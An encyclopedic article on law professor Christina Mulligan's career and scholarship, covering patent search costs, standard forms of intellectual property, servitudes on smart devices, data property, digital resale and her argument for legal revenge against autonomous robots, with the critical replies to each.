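# Christina Mulligan: career and scholarship on property, technology and the Constitution

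## Education, legal practice and first writings, 2004 to 2014

Christina Mulligan is Dean's Research Scholar and Professor of Law at Brooklyn Law School in New York. She writes about intellectual property (legal rights over intangible creations, chiefly copyright and patents), the ownership of digital goods and data, and how to read the United States Constitution. In a 2018 essay, "Revenge Against Robots", she argues that the law might let people take revenge on autonomous machines that have harmed them.

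### Training and early posts

Mulligan received her bachelor's degree in philosophy from Harvard in June 2004. She also worked there as a teaching assistant in mathematics, a background that shows in her later article on patents. According to the curriculum vitae that Brooklyn Law School publishes, she spent her first year of law school at Georgetown University in 2005–2006, finished in the top tenth of her class and transferred to Harvard Law School, where she received her law degree (J.D.) in June 2008. There she was an editor of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* and a research assistant to Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law.

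She spent two law school summers at the commercial firm Winston & Strawn, which offered her a job, but in September 2008 she joined the Institute for Justice in Arlington, Virginia. The institute is a libertarian nonprofit law firm that represents clients for free in lawsuits against governments over matters such as property rights, free speech and occupational licensing. She worked there as a staff attorney until November 2009. In the first half of 2010 she was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research center on law and new technology.

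From July 2010 to August 2011, Mulligan worked as a law clerk for Judge Charles F. Lettow of the United States Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, including claims that it has used a patented invention without permission. She then returned to the Information Society Project for two years as a postdoctoral associate. In 2013–2014 she taught cybercrime, internet law and intellectual property as an assistant professor at the University of Georgia. She moved to Brooklyn in the fall of 2014.

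### Technology that enforces the law

Mulligan published her first article in the year she left law school. In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, Mulligan (2008) considered when to limit and when to use technology. Ordinary enforcement is incomplete, since no police force watches every road. Perfect enforcement would either make breaking the law impossible or detect every breach.

Her opening examples were existing practices. Cameras photographed cars that ran red lights, and some bars recorded information from driver's licenses to show that their customers were old enough to drink. The other two concerned copyright, the right to control the copying of a work. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body, used automated crawlers to search the web for illegal copies of songs, and Apple's iTunes store embedded the buyer's identifying information in every track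 it sold.

Her former employer published a book chapter on the same idea that year, *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet* (Zittrain, 2008). According to Stanford CIS (2010), an internet law center, he distinguished designs that make punishment more likely, such as traffic-light cameras, from designs that make the wrong itself difficult or impossible, such as speed bumps. Mulligan divided the subject into perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. Her opening examples are closest to surveillance, because a driver can still run a red light and the owner of an iTunes track can still copy it for a friend, but each leaves evidence behind.

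Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, complained that Mulligan named these three kinds of enforcement but did not consider them separately. The complaint matters if prevention differs in kind from the other two, as Rich thinks it does. A camera makes drivers who choose to speed more likely to be punished, whereas a car that cannot speed removes the choice. He cites an American rule of the 1970s that briefly required new cars to have an interlock, so that nobody could drive without a seatbelt. Public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement. Rich also argues that prevention stops the rare crimes that do good and stifles debate about whether a rule should exist. Custers (2023), in *The Right to Break the Law?*, later based an argument on a related worry, that perfect enforcement by technology impedes the development of legal systems.

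Part of Rich's disagreement with Mulligan is about scope. He analyzes only government mandates, partly because the Constitution applies to state action. Three of her four opening examples involve private businesses monitoring their customers or strangers, to which constitutional limits on the state mostly do not apply.

### The cost of finding a patent

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited term, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Copyright infringement requires copying, but a firm can infringe a patent by coming up with the same invention on its own, even if it has never heard of the patent.

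Mulligan and Lee (2013), in *Scaling the Patent System*, asked what it would cost firms to find the patents they are supposed to respect. Her co-author, Timothy B. Lee, is a computer scientist and journalist who was then an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The paper first circulated in March 2012. It opens with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection that central planners assume they already have knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. Mulligan and Lee argue that patent theorists make the same mistake when they assume everyone knows about every patent.

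To measure the problem, they borrowed "Big-O" notation, which computer scientists use to describe how fast a task grows as its input grows. The notation includes only the fastest-growing term of a formula. They gave the example of a chess tournament with a single board and one-hour games. If each of n players meets every other player, there are n(n−1)/2 games, which is O(n²), and a tournament of 100 players takes more than six months. If the loser of each game drops out, there are n−1 games, which is O(n), and 100 players finish in about four days.

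Patent searching resembles the slower tournament. Suppose that n firms each make one widget and hold one patent, and that a lawyer needs an hour to compare a widget with a patent. Each firm must check its widget against the other firms' n−1 patents, so the industry spends n(n−1) hours. With 30,000 firms, that is almost 900 million hours, or about fifteen full-time lawyers for every firm.

A county indexes its land records by location, so a clerk can find a parcel about as quickly in a large archive as in a small one. Chemical patents can likewise be looked up by formula, as the Food and Drug Administration's "Orange Book" allows for medicines. Software has nothing like a formula. Applicants describe their inventions in whatever words they choose, and courts can extend a patent to things "equivalent" to what it literally covers. Mulligan and Lee cite a patent, filed in 1983, on a kiosk that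 would copy music onto tapes in shops. Although the patent mentions neither the internet nor personal computers, its owner sued companies for selling software and documents online, and the litigation took more than seven years.

Their estimate for software multiplies the number of firms by the number of patents. Almost every medium or large firm writes some code, and even Kraft Foods and the Green Bay Packers football team have been sued over software patents, so they put the number of firms at 600,000. The patent office was issuing about 40,000 software patents a year, which makes 24 billion pairs of firm and patent. Reviewing each pair for ten minutes would take 4 billion hours, or 2 million lawyers working 2,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, it would cost $400 billion. The entire software industry was worth $225.5 billion in 2010.

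Mulligan and Lee called the $400 billion figure highly speculative. They put more weight on the supply of lawyers, because the United States had only about 40,000 registered patent attorneys and agents. This argument is stronger, since even if the estimate were ten times too high, the work would still require five times as many lawyers as were available. The estimate also covers only one year's new patents and leaves out the hundreds of thousands already in force.

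The lack of an index does little harm where patents are few. The authors found 301 corkscrew patents from 1992 to 2011 and assumed at most 1,500 manufacturers. Checking every corkscrew on the market for infringement would take 75,250 hours, about a year's work for forty lawyers.

They concluded that software firms ignore patents because a dollar spent on searching saves much less than a dollar in lawsuits. They cited findings by James Bessen and Michael Meurer that software patents were more than twice as likely as other patents to be litigated. Those findings fit this explanation, but they would also fit the view that software patents have vaguer boundaries, a problem the authors deliberately set aside.

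Mulligan and Lee argued that better patent examination would not help much, since a valid patent is as hard to find as a bad one. They preferred to exclude software from patenting altogether, or to charge far higher application fees in fields where searching is expensive. They also proposed a defense for independent inventors, who by the figures they cite are the defendants in 90 to 98 percent of patent suits. With that defense, nobody would need to search. A milder version would keep independent inventors liable for a reasonable royalty and reserve injunctions and multiplied damages for proven copying. Mulligan's *Let's ditch software patents*, published in the *Washington Post* in April 2012, argued for abolishing software patents and compared the software business to Russian roulette.

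Sichelman (2015), a law professor who had run a software company and practiced as an attorney, wrote the most detailed reply, *Are There Too Many Patents to Search?* He called the $400 billion figure ridiculous and estimated $8.4 billion instead. He first disputed the assumption that a lawyer needs an hour per patent, but that assumption was used in the widget model. The software estimate used ten minutes, less than Sichelman's own average of twelve. The two totals differ because they assume different numbers of firms that need to search and of patents each firm must read.

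| | Mulligan and Lee | Sichelman |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that need to search | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| New patents to consider per firm, per year | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Minutes per patent | 10 | 12 |
| Share needing no review (licensed, lapsed or in a portfolio) | none | 30% |
| Hours per firm | about 6,700 | 700 |
| Hourly rate | $100 | $200 |
| Total cost per year | $400 billion | $8.4 billion |

Sichelman used smaller counts because most software companies are small consulting shops that almost nobody sues, and only about 1,000 defendants a year faced software patent suits. In his experience, a skilled search also removes 90 to 95 percent of the patents before anyone reads them. Even so, his figures imply 42 million hours of work, which would occupy 21,000 lawyers full time, more than half of the patent bar that Mulligan and Lee had counted. He also granted that a broad search is not worth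 the money for many companies because they are unlikely to be sued, a view close to Mulligan and Lee's.

Freilich (2015), in *Are There Too Many Patents to Search?*, accepted that a lawyer can often dismiss a patent in minutes, but argued that the hard part is finding the last 5 percent, the patents that use unexpected words. A patent on a table might claim a "horizontal surface having at least one vertical leg", and a search for "table" would miss it. One missed patent is enough to expose a product to an infringement claim. Sichelman's numbers depend on searches that discard only irrelevant patents, and neither he nor Freilich had a count of the relevant patents such searches miss. Soon after Mulligan's paper first circulated, the patent law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner had raised a different doubt. In *Are Software Patent FTO's Really that Hard to Do?*, it asked whether software patents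 are impossible to index or whether nobody has tried. ("FTO" stands for freedom to operate, the trade's name for such a search.) The firm carries out these searches for clients, so it has an interest in the answer.

Mulligan and Lee thought artificial intelligence might one day search software patents as effectively as a chemical database searches molecules, but they doubted it would happen soon. In 2015 Sichelman reported that Google had tested automated search against its own lawyers. The software was more accurate and took minutes, while the lawyers took four hours. A later article in the *Virginia Law Review*, *Patents' New Salience*, argues that technology is greatly reducing the cost of finding and enforcing patents. If that is right, the search problem shrinks, but firms that used to ignore patents safely face more risk because patent owners can also find them more easily.

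### Standard forms for intellectual property

A firm that has found the right patent or copyright still has to work out who may do what with it. Mulligan addressed this problem in "A Numerus Clausus Principle for Intellectual Property", published in the *Tennessee Law Review* in 2013.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, while property rights also bind strangers. A trespasser, for example, can be liable without ever having agreed to stay off the land. Perhaps for that reason, the law allows almost any contract but only a few forms of property. Someone can hold land outright (in "fee simple"), for life, under a lease or in a handful of other ways, but cannot invent a new kind of ownership. Civil lawyers call this rule *numerus clausus*, Latin for "the number is closed", and Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith brought the term into American property scholarship in 2000. Patents and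 copyrights have almost no such limit. Their owners can split them up as they please and grant licenses (permissions to use something on stated conditions without owning it) on nearly any terms.

According to the blog Written Description, Mulligan drew three justifications for standard forms of property from land law. Standard forms make property easier to sell. They make it easier for outsiders to learn how someone holds a thing, since there are only a few possibilities to check. They also help the parties themselves understand and verify what they have. She argued that all three apply with more force to intellectual property than to land, because its boundaries are harder to see. Nobody can mark the boundaries of an invention as a surveyor marks the edge of a field, and two people may reach the same invention independently. Custom license terms add to the uncertainty.

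One of her examples is a television series released on DVD with a new soundtrack because an attempt to relicense the original songs had failed. Viewers had received the series and its music as one work, but the rights remained separate, and permission for one use did not cover the next. She also described the confusion that followed when the copyright in the Betty Boop cartoons was separated from the copyright in the character.

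Mulligan would impose standard forms only in "pockets" where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because they can frustrate what the parties intend and make it harder for sellers to charge different buyers different prices. She found patents a weaker candidate than copyright because patent licensees tend to know what they are signing, patents expire comparatively soon, and a central registry of licenses might clear up much of the confusion. This is in slight tension with her point about invisible boundaries, which is strongest for patents. But standard forms would not solve that problem, since they show a buyer how someone holds a right and would not help a software firm that does not know the right exists.

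Mulligan saw the greater need in copyright, because consumers routinely accept license terms they have not read. Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted to skipping the fine print. The first sale doctrine lets the buyer of a printed book resell it, and Mulligan proposed a digital version that would let the buyer of a song or a film pass it on freely, provided that only one device played it at a time.

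Mulligan also thought that the experience of copyright weighed against giving property developers a right to a share of the price each time a house was sold. Developers in Texas had argued for such a right on the grounds that copyright already allowed similar arrangements and that the change would be efficient.

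## Brooklyn Law School and the ownership of devices and data, 2014 to 2025

Mulligan started at Brooklyn Law School as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor in 2016 and a full professor in 2018, and served as vice dean from January 2019 to June 2022. According to Brooklyn Law School, she also held visiting appointments at Yale Law School in the spring terms of 2016, 2018 and 2024, and taught internet law there.

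### Restrictions that follow an object

At Brooklyn, Mulligan turned from the ownership of copyrights to the ownership of household objects. Mulligan (2017) explained in *How the Internet of Things challenges our understanding of privacy* that the buyer of a mechanical watch owns all of it, but the buyer of a smart watch usually owns only the strap and the shell. The manufacturer keeps ownership of the copy of the software inside and licenses it to the buyer. The license may forbid commercial use, changes to the code, repairs by unapproved mechanics or transfer to anyone else.

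When the owner of a smart thermostat with licensed software sells it secondhand, the new owner gets the hardware outright. But the seller can pass on only the permission she had to run the software. If the license forbids transfer, the new owner has no permission to run it, and if the license allows transfer on conditions, he has to accept them. The license therefore works much like a personal property servitude, which is a restriction on a movable object that binds every later owner. If the manufacturer had sold the copy of the software instead of licensing it, the first sale doctrine would have let the buyer pass it on freely.

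In *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things*, Mulligan (2016) observed that such restrictions would be unenforceable if the product had gears inside instead of chips. The law allows many servitudes on land but disfavors them on movable goods, which she explained by the burden on outsiders of learning what they are buying. This burden was also one of her reasons for a *numerus clausus* in intellectual property. Land is immobile, expensive and seldom sold, whereas small objects move around, look alike and change hands every day. David Fagundes, who reviewed a 2014 draft for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, noted that it makes sense to spend $1,000 checking the title to a $200,000 lot, but nobody would spend that on a $200 watch.

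Mulligan concluded that flexible forms of ownership suit things that are distinct, valuable and rarely encountered, while standard forms suit things that are interchangeable, cheap and in constant use. By that test, a famous painting might reasonably carry an unusual restriction, but a thermostat should not. In her 2017 essay, she added that owners know better than manufacturers what they need their property to do. One of her examples was John Deere, which gave only approved repairers access to its tractors' software, although farmers complained that they could not wait for one.

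In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, Klerman and Bechtold make what they describe as the first sustained argument for these servitudes. They would use existing registries and new technologies to tell buyers whether an object carries a restriction. Anyone who wanted a restriction would pay a fee to register it and another to renew it. Like a pollution tax, the fees would make those who benefit from a restriction pay for the trouble it causes strangers. Restrictions that nobody values any longer, or whose owners have disappeared, would lapse because nobody would renew them.

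This answers much of Mulligan's argument about cheap goods, since few manufacturers would keep paying to restrict a $200 watch. It does less to address how often people deal with such goods, because even a quick search becomes a burden when a buyer has to repeat it for every gadget. The scheme would also need courts to stop enforcing unregistered restrictions. Manufacturers already restrict resale and repair through software licenses without paying a fee, so they would otherwise have little reason to register.

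Fagundes had raised a similar problem with Mulligan's argument. He accepted her account of why the law disfavors servitudes on goods, but he thought the threat to owners came mainly from contract. Manufacturers say they never sell the software, so a property rule about things people have bought does not apply to it.

In *Licenses and the Property/Contract Interface*, Mulligan (2018) treated the end-user license as a hybrid of property and contract. The company holds rights against a great many people, as a property owner does, but it knows or could know who they are, as a party to a contract does. She argued that users need more protection than contract law usually gives them, because the company writes the terms and no single user has enough at stake to bargain over them.

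Later work suggests that Fagundes correctly predicted the source of the pressure. In *Contract-wrapped property*, D'Onfro (2024) found that companies had begun to use contract terms to bind later owners of goods that contain no restricted software. Because courts asked only whether buyers had agreed to the contract, they in effect allowed servitudes on movable goods without noticing that they had changed property law.

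### A right not to lose data

In "Copyright Without Copying" (2017), Mulligan proposed abolishing authors' exclusive right to reproduce their works and strengthening their other rights in exchange. She thought copyright law was misguided in its concern with counting digital copies. The same idea underlies her work with James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, on what it means to own data.

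*Data Property*, which Grimmelmann and Mulligan published in 2023, begins with Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer who kept backup copies of his footage on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012 the United States charged the site's leaders with copyright infringement and ordered its hosting companies to disconnect the servers. Goodwin's own hard drive crashed around the same time. The government said it had released the servers to Carpathia, one of the hosting companies. Carpathia said it could not reach the files without MegaUpload's help, which MegaUpload could not pay for until the government released some of the company's assets. Years later, Carpathia appears to have worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to let users retrieve their lawful files.

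Goodwin's copyright in his videos did not help him. Copyright lets an author stop others from reproducing, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying a work. Neither the government nor Carpathia had done any of those things, and copyright includes no right to prevent deletion or to demand access. Other users might have had no copyright at all. A family's genealogical records, for example, may consist entirely of facts, which copyright does not protect.

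Grimmelmann and Mulligan propose a right not to be deprived of data one controls. They define possession of data as control over an instance, a physical embodiment of the data such as the copy on one hard drive. Goodwin possessed his videos because he could download, change or delete the copy on MegaUpload's servers, even though he did not own the servers. A cinema audience has access to a film but does not possess it, because watching the film does not enable anyone to make another instance.

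Thousands of people can possess the same data at once, which is not true of a car. Extra copies add little. Someone who has *Pride and Prejudice* on a laptop, a flash drive and a cloud account can do no more with the text than someone who has it only on a laptop, though either would lose the novel by losing their last copy.

The authors therefore distinguish dispossession, the wrongful loss of control over all instances of one's data, from lesser interference. They model dispossession on conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying another person's movable property. Interference corresponds to "trespass to chattels", which covers less serious meddling with someone's goods and usually requires proof of harm. The owner could ask a court to order the data restored or the interference stopped, and could claim money for the loss.

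| What happens | Result under data property |
|---|---|
| A hacker erases the owner's only instance | Dispossession |
| A hacker erases one instance, and recovering the backup takes days | Interference |
| A hacker erases one instance, but the owner can use another at once | Usually no liability |
| A service wrongly locks a user out just before a deadline | Interference |
| Someone alters a spreadsheet, and the owner has to check every line | Interference |
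| Someone else uses or publishes their own copy | No violation |

These rules protect the information, not the computer file. Johan David Michels and Christopher Millard proposed in 2022 that English law treat files as property. If a hacker downloads one of Goodwin's videos, uploads an identical copy and deletes the original, then on a simple file-based view the hacker has destroyed something Goodwin owned. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would call it a minor interference, because Goodwin still has his video.

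Data property would leave many uses of data unrestricted. The buyer of a database could make and distribute any number of copies unless another law or a contract forbade it. By contrast, the European Union's database right lets whoever invested in compiling a database prevent others from extracting and reusing its contents. People would also gain no rights over information merely because it is about them. If hackers obtained medical records from a doctor's cloud service, the doctor would have a data property claim, but the patient would have to rely on privacy law.

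Grimmelmann and Mulligan are less consistent about unauthorized copying. They describe a customer who copies a bookstore's inventory list from a USB drive on the counter, and they conclude that data property adds nothing to the store's existing rights. Yet they would let the doctor sue the hackers, even if the hackers only copied her records and left them intact. They also write that data property forbids extracting information from someone else's instance without permission. On that reading, the right covers some copying as well as loss, so the bookstore should have a claim too.

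American courts were already deciding such cases. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased computer equipment from Nationwide Mutual Insurance and kept personal emails and customer data on its system. When Nationwide ended his contract, it took back the equipment and cut off his access. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion of the data, although he did not own the computers.

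Courts elsewhere have split over whether to follow that decision. The Supreme Court of Arkansas and courts applying Massachusetts law have accepted claims for conversion of electronic data. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia have refused to recognize them, as have federal courts applying the law of Texas and Wisconsin. Courts also disagree about whether owners who still have their data can sue for conversion. A federal court in Washington State let such a claim go forward, but a North Carolina court required the owner to have lost access. The definition of dispossession in "Data Property" supports the North Carolina rule.

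### Selling a digital work

Mulligan next applied the framework to copyrighted works in *Data Property & Digital Sales* (2025), which argues that copyright law has no coherent concept of a digital sale. Large copyright owners almost always license their works because licensing gives them more control. But even a musician who wanted to sell a file as simply as a CD could not meaningfully do so, and would have to learn licensing law instead. Mulligan argues that small changes in how courts and lawyers understand copyright would allow a standard definition of a digital sale.

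The way courts identify a copy is an obstacle to reselling digital files. ReDigi ran a service for reselling music files, with software meant to remove the seller's copy. The first sale doctrine covers only the "particular" copy that someone bought. Kawabata explains in *Unresolved Textual Tension* that the trial court took this to mean the specific place on a disk where the buyer had stored the music, so a file written anywhere else was a new reproduction. On this reasoning, someone who downloads an album can resell it only by handing over the disk. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the result, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Digital Limitations on the First Sale Doctrine and the Nature of Ownership* (2019).

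"Data Property" focuses instead on who controls the data before and after a transfer. The giver keeps the data in a nonexclusive transfer and loses it in an exclusive one. Suppose a musician sells an album from her website for $10. The buyer downloads the file and she keeps her master, so two people possess the recording after the sale instead of one. The buyer owns the data he controls, and the musician may not delete it from his computer or lock him out of it. Her copyright still prevents him from selling further copies while keeping his own.

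A year later the buyer resells the album for $4, sending the file to a second buyer and deleting every instance he has. This transfer is exclusive because he loses possession as the second buyer gains it, as he would with a vinyl record. If copyright law defined the sale by control of the data, the first sale doctrine could cover the resale even though a computer made a new copy. If he kept a backup, the transfer would be nonexclusive and he would infringe the musician's copyright.

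In 2013 Mulligan proposed a digital first sale rule for buyers of songs and films. The later article also considers creators who want to sell. A clear definition would help these creators most, because companies that prefer licensing would have no new reason to sell. Public Knowledge's *Ownership Used to Mean Something* describes a more limited reform, California's AB 2426, which makes the terms of digital "purchases" more transparent but does not give buyers ownership.

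### Objections to owning data

Many critics of data ownership object to a right to control information about oneself. They argue that such a right would treat privacy as a commodity, that people would sign it away as readily as they now accept privacy policies, or that it would let people stop others from speaking about them. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, argues that such a system would protect consumers reasonably well only if the law added many exceptions to the ordinary rules of ownership. Data property avoids these objections because it gives people no new rights over information about them that others hold. It also doesn't help someone whose details are in a data broker's files, because the broker controls those files and would own them.

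Scholars of intellectual property worry that exclusive rights in data would shrink the public domain and obstruct research and competition. Data property largely avoids this objection too, since anyone with a lawful copy may use and share the data. To limit the right's reach, Grimmelmann and Mulligan also propose that someone who acquires data that another person copied wrongfully should be liable only if they knew of the wrong.

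Even a property right with a narrow scope faces the objection that data cannot be property at all. In *Data Objects*, Seng and Low (2024) direct most of their criticism at Michels and Millard but extend it to Grimmelmann and Mulligan. They point out that "property" can mean a right over a thing, which binds everyone, or simply an asset. A debt is an asset, but it is only a right against one debtor. Grimmelmann and Mulligan cite French and Louisiana law, which count copyrights and other rights as property, to show that people can own intangible things. Seng and Low reply that these examples confuse the two meanings. They have a point about the examples, but a state could still forbid strangers to delete other people's data without settling what "property" means.

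Seng and Low also find the American proposal too vague, because Grimmelmann and Mulligan say that data counts as a thing when people recognize it as one. A test set out by an English judge in 1965 requires property to be definable and identifiable by third parties. That test does not bind American courts, and Seng and Low quote critics who call it circular. Still, the vagueness could cause problems in practice. If a hacker erased Goodwin's original footage and left him a compressed version, a court would have to decide whether he still had the same data. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would allow a claim for interference when a backup is harder to use, but they do not say how much data a copy can lack and still count as a backup.

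Seng and Low also object that computers do not really transfer files. They copy a file to the new device and delete the original, and deletion often removes only the reference the computer uses to find the data. This counts against any theory that treats a file like a cow, which only one person can possess at a time. It does not refute a right against dispossession, since Goodwin could lose his last copy of a video even if a thousand strangers still had theirs. But it is a serious problem for digital resale, because the musician in the example cannot easily check that the first buyer has deleted the album. Grimmelmann and Mulligan acknowledge the same difficulty when a lender seizes data as collateral and the borrower may have hidden another copy.

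In *The Platform-Property Paradox*, Guggenberger (2026) argues more generally that the power to exclude others normally makes owners bear the effects of what they do, divides the world into manageable pieces and protects liberty. In digital markets, he argues, these functions conflict. His argument applies less to data property than it would to an exclusive right in information, because data owners could not stop others from using their own copies. Data property would still strengthen a platform's legal control over the data it already holds.

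Contracts may limit what data property achieves, as they do with smart devices. Grimmelmann and Mulligan compare cloud storage to a bailment, in which one person looks after another's goods, as a coat check does. A storage company would then have to take ordinary care of its customers' data. Dropbox tells users in its terms that "Your Stuff is yours", but it also tries to exclude liability for losing it, and Amazon's terms are similar. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would let companies disclaim some of these duties but don't say which. Until courts or legislatures decide, a property right in data would protect users better against hackers than against the companies that store their files.

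The online accounts of people who have died raise a similar problem. Seng and Low note that contract terms, rather than property law, generally determine whether a platform may delete such an account, unless a statute intervenes. In April 2026, Mulligan gave a talk at Yale on data property, bailments and descendibility (whether property passes to heirs).

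## "Revenge Against Robots" and the replies to it, 2017 to 2025

When an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can make its manufacturer, programmer or owner pay. In *Revenge against Robots*, published in the South Carolina Law Review, Mulligan (2018) argued that payment may not be enough and that the law might also let victims take revenge on the machine itself. She calls her argument "outlandish" but means it seriously. Mulligan, then an associate professor, had already discussed the idea in *Shutting Down Hal* (2017), an episode of the law podcast Oral Argument.

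### What compensation leaves out

Lawyers often say that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, exists to make victims whole, which in practice means paying them. Mulligan imagines a society where a government or charity quickly pays a pedestrian injured by a driver at least as much as a lawsuit would. The driver walks away, pays no more for insurance and perhaps never thinks about the pedestrian again. She expects readers to feel a "nagging frustration" at this.

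Mulligan distinguishes retribution, which gives wrongdoers what they deserve, from revenge, which also serves the victim's desire to get even. She treats revenge as only a means to satisfaction, a victim's sense that the standing lost through a wrong has been restored. Satisfaction can also come from an apology, a court's judgment or a symbolic award, such as the $1 that the singer Taylor Swift won in 2017 from a radio host who had groped her. Dueling once gave satisfaction to both parties, often after a single round of shots that hit nobody.

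The pedestrian's case shows that money from a third party can fail to fully satisfy a victim, but it doesn't show that the driver has to suffer. Swift was satisfied with $1, which cost the defendant almost nothing. Someone hit by a driverless car might likewise be satisfied with a public finding about what went wrong, without anyone needing to punish the car.

### Whether revenge satisfies

Mulligan cites two psychology papers on this question, which support different answers. In *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011) tested whether seeing the offender suffer is enough to satisfy victims, or whether the offender must also understand the suffering as a response to the wrong. They found weak support for the first idea and much stronger support for the second.

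Jarrett's *What makes revenge sweet?* (2011) describes their three experiments. In the first, 83 students exchanged essays with a partner, who seemed to give them an unfairly low mark that affected their pay. Some could then cut the partner's pay, while others saw the partner lose money in a lottery. Both groups were about equally satisfied, but those who took revenge tended to be more satisfied if the partner sent a message admitting fault. In the second, the partner could be punished only by a lottery, and the partner's loss of course credit pleased students only if the partner also sent such a message. In the third, the partner claimed most of the raffle tickets they had earned together. Students who took revenge were more satisfied than those who did not only if the partner's message showed an understanding of the punishment.

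This is a problem for revenge on a robot, which may understand nothing. Mulligan accepts this and proposes that an authority or the public formally recognize the punishment instead. The experiments did not test that substitute, but they suggest that belief matters a great deal, because the students were responding to a staged message from a partner who never existed. A robot could produce the same words, but its victim would know that no person had written them.

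The other paper, *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), is less favorable to revenge of any kind. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert had 48 students play an investment game with three partners whom a computer secretly controlled. One partner urged everyone to contribute, then stopped contributing and kept taking a share. Some students could spend their own winnings to fine her, and 14 of the 15 in the final analysis did. Their mood averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among students who could not fine her. Ten minutes later the punishers were also thinking about her more. Other students, asked to imagine that they could fine her, predicted a mood of 4.53.

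A further experiment with 75 students compared imposing a punishment with watching one. Those who could impose the fine averaged 3.74, those who saw another player impose it averaged 4.33, and those who saw no punishment averaged 4.58. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. If the same holds for robots, a victim would do better to let an official destroy the machine than to smash it personally, but might gain nothing from either.

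Mulligan quotes the first of these results in a footnote and concludes that harming a wrongdoer does not by itself create satisfaction. Her conclusion is milder than the finding that punishers felt worse. However, the students had lost only a few dollars, and the researchers measured mood rather than standing. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues later measured something closer to her concept by asking victims how strong and respected they felt after getting back at an offender. Victims who felt stronger were more satisfied, as were victims who saw a moral change in the offender. The science news service idw describes other experiments in which people who sought revenge felt better after taking it, but felt even better when nobody was punished.

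### Darling's argument in reverse

Mulligan gives two examples of people attacking an object rather than its maker. A man in Kentucky shot down a drone over his house, and in the film *Office Space* frustrated workers carry a printer into a field and destroy it with a baseball bat. She expects such anger to be stronger toward robots that seem social and act on their own.

Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, has argued for laws against cruelty to lifelike robots. She adapts Immanuel Kant's view that a man who shoots a dog too old to work breaches no duty to the dog but damages his own humane qualities. By the same reasoning, abusing a robot can be bad for the abuser even if the robot has no feelings. Mulligan accepts that people should treat robots in whatever way is good for people, but she argues that if formal revenge on a robot that has done harm helps the victim recover, the law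 should allow it.

Mulligan claims only that people should punish robots *if* doing so brings the right kind of psychological benefit. But the benefit she hopes for and the harm Darling fears could occur together. Carlsmith and colleagues recount an experiment by Brad Bushman in which angry students hit a punching bag and then behaved more aggressively toward the person who had insulted them. A punching bag has done nothing wrong, and a courtroom might restrain people in a way that a laboratory does not, but the experiment still offers little support for letting people hit robots with a baseball bat. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, add that voice assistants usually present as female, so cruel punishments could reinforce attitudes that enable violence against women.

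Mulligan also concedes that revenge might have little effect on people who keep in mind that robots feel nothing. De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, found something similar in interviews with eleven people who had close relationships with Replika or ChatGPT. One woman excused ChatGPT for forgetting things because OpenAI had designed it that way, though she did not excuse her husband. Another became angry when her AI companion told her untruths, then blamed herself for losing sight of what it was. A third became more involved in the quarrel and asked her companion whether it really saw her as it had said. These people were fond of their companions, so they may have forgiven more readily than an injured stranger would. But if anger fades when people remember how a machine works, it may not last until a court hearing.

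### The gardening robot

Mulligan's argument for blaming robots concerns learning systems whose behavior their designers cannot explain. If a part breaks, she would expect victims to blame the manufacturer instead. If many identical devices make the same error, she would suspect negligent design even if nobody could find the fault.

Mulligan's example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers cannot explain the behavior. The windows would not have broken if the programmers had never built the robot, but thousands of other events were also necessary for the damage to occur. Legal responsibility therefore depends on proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. Mulligan argues that the makers could not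 reasonably have foreseen the damage and that the robot's own experiences came between their work and the broken glass. She concludes that the robot is the proximate cause and that being angry with it is as rational as being angry with a dog that bites the mailman.

Mulligan's argument moves too quickly from ruling out the makers to holding the robot responsible. When lightning breaks a window, no person is the proximate cause, but that doesn't make the lightning responsible. Her argument also depends on the claim that the robot is an agent, which she supports by comparing robots with animals. Whether the damage was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. The makers could not have predicted broken windows, but they could have predicted that a machine that keeps learning after its sale would sometimes do damage.

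The comparison with animals raises another difficulty, because people tend to blame the owner. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) divided 179 Americans into two groups. One group read about a robot that attacked an elderly neighbor with dementia who had entered its owner's gated backyard. The other read about an attack on a criminal and rated praise instead of blame. On a seven-point scale, the first group gave the owner about one point more blame than the robot, and the result for a pet was nearly the same. When the attacker was an employee, however, they blamed the employee more than the employer. After an earlier experiment, the researchers had suggested that people treat employees differently because employees are fully autonomous. If so, people may blame robots more as robots become more independent. For now, the finding counts against Mulligan's assumption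 that a victim will see the machine as the main culprit, although the experiment did not involve a robot whose behavior baffled its makers.

### Blame without free will

Mulligan anticipates the objection that a robot cannot deserve punishment because it has no free will. She answers that if free will means the ability to have done otherwise, philosophers have not settled what that ability is or whether humans have it. If it means only that nothing external forced an action and that the agent did what it "intended", autonomous robots have it almost as much as humans do. She concludes that a robot is either as blameworthy as a person or like a rock, to which the idea of deserving does not apply, and that in both cases its moral status gives no reason to spare it.

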